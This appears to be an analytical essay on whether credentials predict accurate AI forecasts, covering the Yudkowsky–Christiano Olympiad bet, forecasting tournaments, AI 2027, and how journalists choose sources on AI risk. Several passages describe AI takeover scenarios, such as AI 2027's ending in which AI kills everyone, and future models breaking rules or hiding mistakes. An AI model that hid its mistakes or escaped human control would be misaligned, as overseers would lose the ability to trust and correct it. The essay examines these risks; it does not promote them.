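If a doctorate or an Oxford post is good evidence that someone understands AI, people who have one should have made more accurate predictions about AI than people who don't. This used to be hard to check because most predictions about AI were vague or had no deadline. Since 2021, researchers, skilled forecasters and amateurs have given probabilities for dozens of events, and many of the deadlines have passed.

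### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster gives an event a probability, p. The outcome, o, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared gap between them:

(p − o)².

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

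Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If an event's true chance is q, the expected score of someone who says p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so forecasters do best by giving the true chance, which makes the first term zero. This is useful in a debate where some people may overstate a danger to get attention and others may understate it to seem sensible.

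### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has a doctorate in computer science. They looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that few adults could solve. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

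In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's description of the test, in which the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as human contestants and no tools or internet. Google also reached gold that month, and Christiano accepted that the event had happened.

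The Forecasting Research Institute had asked participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament about the same achievement. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions.

| Forecaster | Main credential | Probability of gold | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No degree | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
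| Tournament experts | Publications and work in their field | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Christiano | Doctorate in computer science | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Superforecasters | Accurate past forecasts | 2.3% | 0.95 | Under 0.01 |

The only forecaster without a degree did best, and the people chosen for their past accuracy did worst. But all of them did much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. A commenter under Christiano's post guessed 30%, calling it "just an intuition", and would have scored 0.49, better than everyone in the table.

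One question is weak evidence, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. Christiano worked out in advance how much the bet should count. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had failed, the listener should have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later said even this rule was too strict, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

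He also pointed out that he had never worked on AI that proves theorems, so the bet mostly tested a hunch. The bet was also loosely worded. Christiano explained on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that the two men had at different times talked about the end of 2025 and the contest itself as the deadline.

Christiano did better on a related question. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests, and it never did. In 2025 OpenAI's model solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no number for this question, so the two can't be compared on it.

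The most useful expertise in the discussion may have come from a commenter who had won a silver medal at the Olympiad and served on the jury of a similar contest. He argued that winning a gold medal was much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem, because a program could solve most geometry questions by brute calculation. He knew this from judging contests, and a doctorate in machine learning would not have taught him that.

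### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped run the institute's tournament, had studied experts' predictions for decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists with doctorates or long experience predicted political and economic events hardly any better than specialists without them. The tournament extended this kind of test to human extinction. From June to October 2022, 169 people, roughly half experts and half superforecasters, made predictions about AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers. Analysts used applicants' publications and work histories to decide who was an expert.

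The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

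Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI, in percentage points, than about any other danger. The AI specialists among the experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate and not far from the 5% that AI researchers gave in larger surveys.

The institute hoped discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would say. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to support their existing opinions, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts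 about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format may have made agreement harder. Participants exchanged written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by then having forgotten most of his own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is good evidence that comment threads don't settle this dispute, but weaker evidence that nothing else could settle it.

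About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists worry about AI more than most people do, so these ties may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. When a community produces many of the specialists, the effects of credentials and community membership can be hard to separate.

How researchers ask about such small probabilities can affect the answers even more than whom they ask. In a separate survey of the public by the institute, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. Even a much smaller effect among them could be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

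### Who was right about the near future

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average was about as poor as that of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

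The experts did better on AI. The institute looked at four tests of AI ability, including the Olympiad. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% probability to the progress that happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If each test is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82.

The four results seem to favour people with technical credentials, but they are not independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise would make the same people look good on every test. The experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Someone who generally expects technology to advance quickly would have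 done well on AI and badly on hydrogen without knowing much about either.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about extinction. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so a listener can't use these results to decide between 3% and 0.38%.

### The newer panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started surveying a larger panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as recording what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to the second survey from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and staff of policy research groups.

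The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between the predictions of the experts and the superforecasters, and no systematic differences between professions. Groups that make the same predictions will be equally accurate, so knowing whether a computer scientist or an economist made a forecast is little help in judging it. Individuals within each group still disagreed widely.

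Some of the panel's questions already have answers. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI met that condition, 14 years before the deadline. A 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but it doesn't show whether the experts thought a solution by 2026 was at all likely.

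Experts and superforecasters were also slow to expect another advance. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

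Events seem to have brought the views of experts and superforecasters closer together, which discussion had failed to do. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. But these ratings measure how important panellists expected AI to be, and a high rating does not imply that they expected a catastrophe.

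The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier survey. The institute planned to identify its most accurate panellists afterwards, which would allow a direct comparison of panellists' credentials with their scores. For now, the panel's results need careful reading. The institute had to correct one early finding because the question had asked panellists to predict other people's answers.

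People with much less experience have also done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts by 421 people. A website recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Their median forecast for the best model's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of machine learning research, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

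The forecasters predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than test scores. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The results show that beginners can predict test scores, but they don't show how well professors would do, because Epoch AI had no group of senior researchers for comparison.

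### Yudkowsky's record

Listeners can't use group averages to judge how far to trust a particular speaker. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record in a critical 2022 essay. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die soon. Garfinkel noticed that this piece had a large effect on readers even though it contained few new arguments, and he took this as a sign of how much they deferred to Yudkowsky.

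His most striking example was about nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected an advanced form of it by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. He wanted to build a superhuman AI first to prevent this, and two years later he thought his own small team might do so by around 2010. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI had arrived by then.

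Garfinkel also criticised how confident Yudkowsky was in the 2000s that AI would go very suddenly from weak to overwhelming. The arguments for this had large gaps, and other researchers later published reasons to expect slower change. So far AI has improved over many years, at several companies at once and with enormous amounts of computing power, which fits the expectation of slower change better.

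Yudkowsky tells readers to ignore what he wrote before 2002, and some of his defenders compared his nanotechnology prediction to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to stop it. The prediction also closely resembles the one he makes about AI today, which is a fair reason to count it in Yudkowsky's record, though it should weigh less than something he wrote at 40.

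Another AI safety researcher had a better objection, that judging thinkers by their worst predictions rewards people who never make bold claims. He thought that Yudkowsky had been among the first to see which ideas mattered, and that a mixed record comes with doing so. Garfinkel answered that being original and being well calibrated are different abilities. A listener deciding whether to take AI risk seriously should value originality, but needs calibration to judge whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

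Garfinkel admitted cherry-picking his examples, and later that he should have explained how he found them. He also conceded that he had not properly defended his main conclusion, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. His essay is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident more than once, but it can't show how often.

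Yudkowsky's successes are harder to score. His forecast of AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was closer than Christiano's, and he was worried about AI two decades before Hinton and Bengio said much about it. Their later agreement is some evidence that his arguments were good, but it doesn't confirm his prediction, because the catastrophe they all fear has not happened.

### Hinton's radiologists

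At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought AI would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the specialty. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

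Hinton's mistaken prediction was about employment, which was outside his expertise in neural networks. He knew better than almost anyone how quickly the networks were learning to recognise images, but much less about the rest of a radiologist's work, such as advising other doctors, or about how hospitals decide whether a machine is safe to use. A medical student who followed his advice would have given up a well-paid career.

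Within his own field, Hinton was right about neural networks, which he worked on for decades while most AI researchers thought they would lead nowhere. One great success and one famous failure are too few to measure his accuracy, but they fit the idea that he is a better judge of how AI learns than of what society will do with it.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has made mistakes in the opposite direction. In a podcast in early 2022, he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, however large the model became. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this. A listener who knew only about their award could not have predicted that Hinton would expect too much of AI and LeCun too little.

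### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy and later worked at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop in each of the next five years. Clara Collier interviewed him about it in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

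The yearly counts in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) add up to 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were entirely right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was entirely right fell from 7 of 9 in the first year to 7 of 16 in the third, as one would expect when a forecaster looks further ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

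This is an impressive record for anyone, with or without a doctorate. Some of it may still be luck. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and readers remember the one who did well, just as they remember the self-taught researchers who succeeded.

Kokotajlo then led a team that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. He also says adding detail makes a story less likely to be true. A story with ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, has an 11% chance of being right about all of them. A scenario also contains few stated probabilities, so nobody can give it a proper Brier score.

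The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace the project had described in *AI 2027*. For example, the project had expected a score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. By its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

People generally shouldn't grade their own work, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as just beginning to come true or not yet testable. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company whose staff had told the AI 2027 authors that progress would be slower, wrote that many of the predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

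With a few weeks of 2026 left, several of the scenario's predictions for the year can be checked. It put the leading AI company's annual revenue at $55 billion by the end of 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is already above the scenario's figure.

In the scenario, AI was also making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had before late 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The measures differ slightly, but the estimate is close to what the scenario described. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that it had not seen its own progress accelerate significantly.

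Kokotajlo's team did worse on politics and public opinion. Like Hinton and the 421 forecasters, they predicted the technology better than people's reaction to it. They forecast that China would have merged its main AI projects under government direction by mid-2026, but they found no sign of this. They called their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error.

The most important events in AI 2027 are still in the future. In the scenario, researchers get an AI that can replace human programmers in early 2027, and the catastrophe comes later. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also revised these dates more than once, pushing them later during 2025 and bringing them forward in early 2026. Kokotajlo has earned a serious hearing about the next year or two of AI progress, but nothing he has got right so far tests his view of where that progress eventually leads.

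### From progress to catastrophe

Human extinction can happen only once, so estimates of its probability can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's 3% chance of rain can be checked against hundreds of similar days. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at zero will have a perfect score for as long as humans exist.

Even waiting 78 years, until 2100, would hardly help show which group judged the risk better. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of about 1.03. Someone who had considered the two groups equally reliable should then be 50.7% confident that the superforecasters were the better judges.

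Extreme claims are easier to test. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and he gives survival less than a 5% chance. Someone who puts the risk at 10% gives survival a 90% chance. If somebody built superintelligence that way and people survived, the result would favour the second estimate by at least 18 to 1.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a research review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found too little good data to tell whether people who predict the next few years well are also good at predicting the next century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, published by Bostrom's institute, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to predicting extinction because feedback is slow and nobody knows which early events are good signs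 of later ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger still defends making such forecasts, arguing that policymakers already rely on unstated ones.

Forecasters can still be scored on parts of the argument for catastrophe. They can test the first step, that AI will surpass people in general, by predicting what AI will be able to do by a certain date and how much it will speed up research. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Bostrom would say by 2030 that AI with general human ability exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

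Step two is the claim that training produces goals nobody intended. Before the next model is tested, people could predict how often it will break a rule or hide a mistake. Step three, that AI could overpower people, includes narrower claims about hacking and biology. In 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of the danger that its models could help make biological and similar weapons from medium to high. Epoch AI's forecasters had given this only a 30% chance. Step four is about dates, so predictions can be checked against events. Step five is a value judgement, which can't be scored for accuracy.

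Scoring these claims can show which side is more accurate only if the two sides predict different things. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for clear disagreements that events would settle in time, and found only the Olympiad. Newport and Yudkowsky might find another, because Newport doubts that AI can find the ideas it would need to become superintelligent. They could agree now on what would count as such an idea, and each could write down the chance that an AI will find one by 2028.

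## How journalists choose and describe their sources on AI risk

A reporter with a few hours to write about AI can't check how each possible source's past forecasts turned out, but still has to choose whom to call and describe that person in a few words. Researchers have counted who appears in the news, although most of their counts stop before 2023, when Hinton left Google.

### The most mentioned academics

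The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) compares AI academics' standing among their peers with their presence in the news. The Oxford institute, which studies journalism, used Google Scholar to list the 150 most cited AI academics in each of Britain and the United States. It then searched for their names in AI stories published since 1980 by 34 British and 80 American outlets.

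| Group | UK news mentions | UK citations | US news mentions | US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70% | 7.9% |
| The ten most cited | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Academics with industry ties | 56.6% | 15% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Academics with no mentions | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

Journalists paid little attention to the ten most-cited researchers, and more than half of the academics on each list never appeared in the news. Across the two countries, the 16% of listed academics with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions.

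The institute used a statistical model to adjust for field, career length, gender and citations, and estimated that academics with industry ties got 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States. The researchers warn that these estimates are very uncertain. Without the adjustments, academics with industry ties got about 8 times as many mentions per person as others in Britain and about 11 times as many in the United States.

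The institute points out that technology companies hire academics who are already famous, so working for a company may not be what attracts the attention. The count also includes articles about a person as well as articles that quote one, so an academic who runs a company's AI laboratory will appear whenever the laboratory is in the news.

The model showed no significant relationship between citations and mentions, but everyone on the lists was already among the most cited people in the field. Citations may still help an unknown academic get noticed, even if they make little difference at the top. Similarly, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player, but it might hardly predict which professionals score the most.

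Only 12 of the 300 academics had more than 30 mentions. Nine of those 12 had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers, so academics could become some of the best-known voices on AI without a background in computer science. The lists included only people with an academic email address, which ruled out self-taught writers such as Yudkowsky. Hinton and Bengio were also missing because they worked in Canada.

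Technology journalists in Britain told the institute that they keep going back to the same people because finding a new source takes time, and the new person might not say anything usable. One journalist admitted that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you may stick with them for too long. A tabloid reporter described rewriting quotes from other outlets' articles, which the reporter thought came close to stealing. This practice makes agreement in the press look broader than it is, since a scientist's warning that appears in five newspapers may come from a single interview.

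### Company voices

Bengio and Hinton do appear in a Canadian study, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), which examined newspaper articles about AI from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and only a few politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk, were mentioned more often. The most cited critic of AI was Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. Rodney Brooks had dismissed Hawking, among others, for not working in the field.

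One journalist told the Canadian researchers that nobody was better placed to talk about AI than the people making it. That rule is sensible for a story about how neural networks learn, but it works badly for a story about jobs or war, because the reporter ends up interviewing the same computer scientist rather than an expert on those subjects.

Dandurand and colleagues describe these scientists as advocates of AI with a vested interest in its success. That description fits the years they studied better than it fits Bengio's later warnings. By the time their article appeared in April 2023, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He had become well known while journalists were treating him as a guide to AI's promise, and he could now use that recognition to warn about its dangers. Dandurand and colleagues disliked the coverage of these warnings too, because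 they thought it distracted readers from present harms such as racism and disinformation.

American newspapers also rely heavily on company sources. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Reporters tended to call industry sources "AI experts", whereas one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

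Barakat objects that this wording makes people in industry seem like the real authorities, though the objection rests on a few examples. A company's employees may know more about its newest model than any professor can, but they know no more than the professor about whether society could control it. Readers who see only the word "expert" can't tell which kind of knowledge a source has.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, linked the tone of AI coverage to its sources. They studied 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. People from companies appeared in 155 of them, experts who didn't work for companies in 134 and activists in 8. When all the sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles mainly stressed its benefits. When none of the sources had a stake,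 or the article had no sources, 12% did.

The sources may not have caused this difference. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, and one investigating a scandal will look for the company's critics, so the choice of story could determine both the sources and the tone. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity, so the sample is better evidence about AI news in general than about how reporters handle warnings of catastrophe.

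Media researchers disagree about how much attention warnings about AI catastrophe get. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes from several studies that coverage tends to follow the industry and is generally positive. He helped write the Reuters Institute's 2019 study, so his conclusion is not independent of it. He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who thinks some journalists give extinction far too much prominence. Both could be right about the same newspaper if it turns to a small group of computer scientists for both promises and warnings about AI.

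Several other counts published in 2026 also cover earlier years. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* (2026) counted 4,132 sources in 2,548 news items, fewer than a quarter of them women. *AI experts as sources in Dutch daily newspapers 1950–2024* (2026) comes closest to the present, and its preliminary results show a shift in the types of expert that five newspapers used. No published count seems to cover 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether journalists still favour company employees now that so many prominent scientists are warning about what the companies are building.

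### Famous universities in pandemic news

Nobody seems to have measured how much a university's name helps an academic get quoted about AI, but researchers have tried to measure it for COVID-19. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting*, used software to search 66,368 articles that six American outlets published between January and July 2020. The software looked for sentences that reported someone's words and named an organisation, and found 89,130 pairs of speakers and organisations.

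The researchers compared the organisations with lists of universities, federal agencies and think tanks. About 28% matched, and universities made up 22% of the matches, giving roughly 5,300 pairs for studying academic prestige. The 50 highest-ranked universities accounted for about half of the academic mentions. A university's position in a world ranking had a correlation of −0.38 with its number of mentions, where −1 would mean that a better-ranked university always got more. Outlets on the left favoured prestigious universities slightly more than outlets on the right did.

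To test whether journalists called these universities because they had the best public health experts, Dorn and colleagues looked only at 48 leading schools of public health. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every university gets the same number of mentions and close to 1 if one gets nearly all of them, fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. The researchers concluded that journalists were responding to a university's "brand name" more than to its expertise.

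That conclusion is too strong, because the Gini coefficient measures how unevenly journalists spread their attention, not how wisely. If every reporter had called only the best school of public health in the country, the coefficient would have been close to 1. A large university also has more people to quote than a small one, and the analysis didn't adjust for size.

The software also used a loose definition of an expert. One of the researchers' examples of an expert quote comes from a business school's director of admissions, who was talking about students deferring their places. In a check of 100 articles, only 65% of the pairs were correct, though accuracy rose to 87% for academics. The study is good evidence that people at highly ranked universities got more coverage, but much weaker evidence that prestige was the reason.

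### An experiment with science journalists

*How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?*, by the psychologist Julia Bottesini and her colleagues, describes an experiment that isolated the effect of a university's prestige on how journalists judge research. In it, 181 journalists each read eight one-paragraph summaries of invented psychology studies and rated how trustworthy and newsworthy the findings were. The researchers varied the university's prestige, the number of participants, how well the participants represented the wider population and the strength of the statistical result.

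*How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?*, from The Journalist's Resource, reproduces one of the summaries. In it, Harvard scientists randomly assign 550 undergraduates to a few minutes of introspection or a breathing exercise, and report that the introspection group did better at a cooperative game. If Harvard's name impressed journalists, they should have rated a summary like this more highly than one from a less famous university.

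University prestige had no effect on the journalists' ratings, while larger samples raised them by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. The effects of representativeness and statistical strength were inconclusive. The journalists therefore gave weight to sample size, which bears much more on whether a finding is true than prestige does.

These journalists may have been unusually careful. The researchers recruited them through the professional network of Christie Aschwanden, a journalist who has written extensively about psychology findings that other scientists could not reproduce. People who know researchers are studying their judgement may also read more closely than they would on a deadline. Bottesini and her colleagues do not think the result applies to all science journalists or to other fields.

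### Whom to call and what to believe

The two studies seem to conflict because they measured different decisions. In the pandemic, reporters had to choose whom to call before they knew what that person would say, and a university's reputation was one of the few clues they had. In the experiment, Bottesini's team had already given the journalists the finding and the number of participants, which were better clues than a university's reputation.

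Prestige can shape the news even if it never affects how journalists judge what people say. Suppose a famous university and an obscure one have equally good virologists, and reporters call the famous one for 80 stories out of 100 and the obscure one for the other 20. If the reporters judge every answer by the same standard and half the conversations at each university produce a usable quote, the famous university will appear in 40 stories and the obscure one in 10.

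Prestige can also influence how journalists check a finding. Many of Bottesini's participants said they ask outside experts whether a study is sound, which means choosing whom to call again, and they often mentioned the journal's prestige. In *When prestige trumps quality in science reporting*, Ely discusses the same concern with Alice Fleerackers, a media researcher who studies how journalists decide which journals to trust. A reporter who relies on a journal's name will take Bengio's 2024 paper in *Science* more seriously than the case MIRI published on its own website, even if the arguments are equally good.

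An author's prestige can sway people even when they have the work itself to judge. Academics reviewed a full finance paper for Huber and colleagues, and a Nobel laureate's name made them much less likely to reject it. Bottesini's experiment varied only the university, and its scientists were fictitious, so journalists who are unmoved by "Harvard" might still be swayed by "Nobel Prize winner".

Most warnings of AI catastrophe give reporters less to check than a psychology study does. A forecast that AI will escape human control has no sample size, and a reporter may not know enough to find a weak step in the argument. A reporter in that position is more like someone choosing whom to call about a new virus, and the speaker's reputation probably matters more than it did in Bottesini's experiment.

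### The White House briefing

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the open letter that Bengio had signed. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy told her that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. She replied that a government blueprint from the previous October already addressed a number of the letter's concerns and that officials were working on a broader approach.

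Doocy then cited an "expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", who had said that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that the government had a process. He read out the prediction again, to more laughter, and she thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter introduced a question about an American detained by Russia as "a little more serious topic".

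The expert was Yudkowsky, but Doocy did not name him or mention his education, so people who laughed when they first heard the prediction from Doocy were not reacting to Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. This fits Yudkowsky's theory that strangers reject his ideas because they sound like science fiction, and only later bring up his lack of a doctorate.

The exchange is still a poor test of that theory, because Doocy's two questions differed in several ways. The letter, which a thousand people had signed, made a milder claim. The prediction that everyone would die came from one person, and Doocy presented it partly as a joke. The room might have laughed just as loudly if he had attributed the same sentence to Hinton.

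Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, described the exchange for The Independent and did not name Yudkowsky, who had made the prediction, either. Asher did mention that MIRI was in Berkeley and that its past donors included the investor Peter Thiel. Asher also wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", which makes it sound as if MIRI, rather than the Future of Life Institute, had published the open letter.

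Journalists often name an institution instead of a person. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (Peng, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2020) analysed 223,587 stories about scientific papers in American outlets. Authors whom journalists were most likely to mention, such as the first and last on each paper, had on average a 41% chance of being named, and only a 24% chance in general news outlets.

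When covering research by authors at American institutions, journalists were more likely to replace an author's name with a phrase such as "researchers at the University of Michigan" if the name was East Asian or African. Peng and colleagues suggest that journalists think naming the institution will serve their story better than naming the author. They compared stories from the same outlet about similar research, but acknowledge that their data cannot prove what caused the difference.

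Doocy may have left out Yudkowsky's name for a similar reason. Few viewers would have recognised it, whereas "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" sounds like it could be part of a university. The description would have been less impressive if Doocy had added that the expert co-founded the institute.

### Godfathers, boffins and decision theorists

Eight news reports, five from spring 2023 and three from 2026, show some of the labels journalists attach to people who discuss AI risk, but they are too few to indicate how common each label is.

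Journalists usually label Hinton the "godfather of AI". Fortune's *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) used the nickname in place of his name in its headline. Later that month, the Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) introduced him as "a computer scientist known as the godfather of artificial intelligence". Two headlines from 2026 also call him the "Godfather of AI", one for his account of how humanity could end and the other for a report that he had joined calls to slow AI down.

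"Godfather of AI" is an informal title that refers to Hinton's part in creating modern AI. That work is a good reason to listen to him on how neural networks learn, but readers may take the title as a sign that he is an authority on everything AI might do. Axios also gave the title to LeCun in a 2026 headline. He disagrees with Hinton and has called the fear of an AI takeover ridiculous, so readers can't rely on the title to decide whom to believe.

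The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) cited a more precise credential, the Turing Award. It also reported that LeCun, the third winner, had not signed the statement on extinction, so readers could see that the award does not settle the question.

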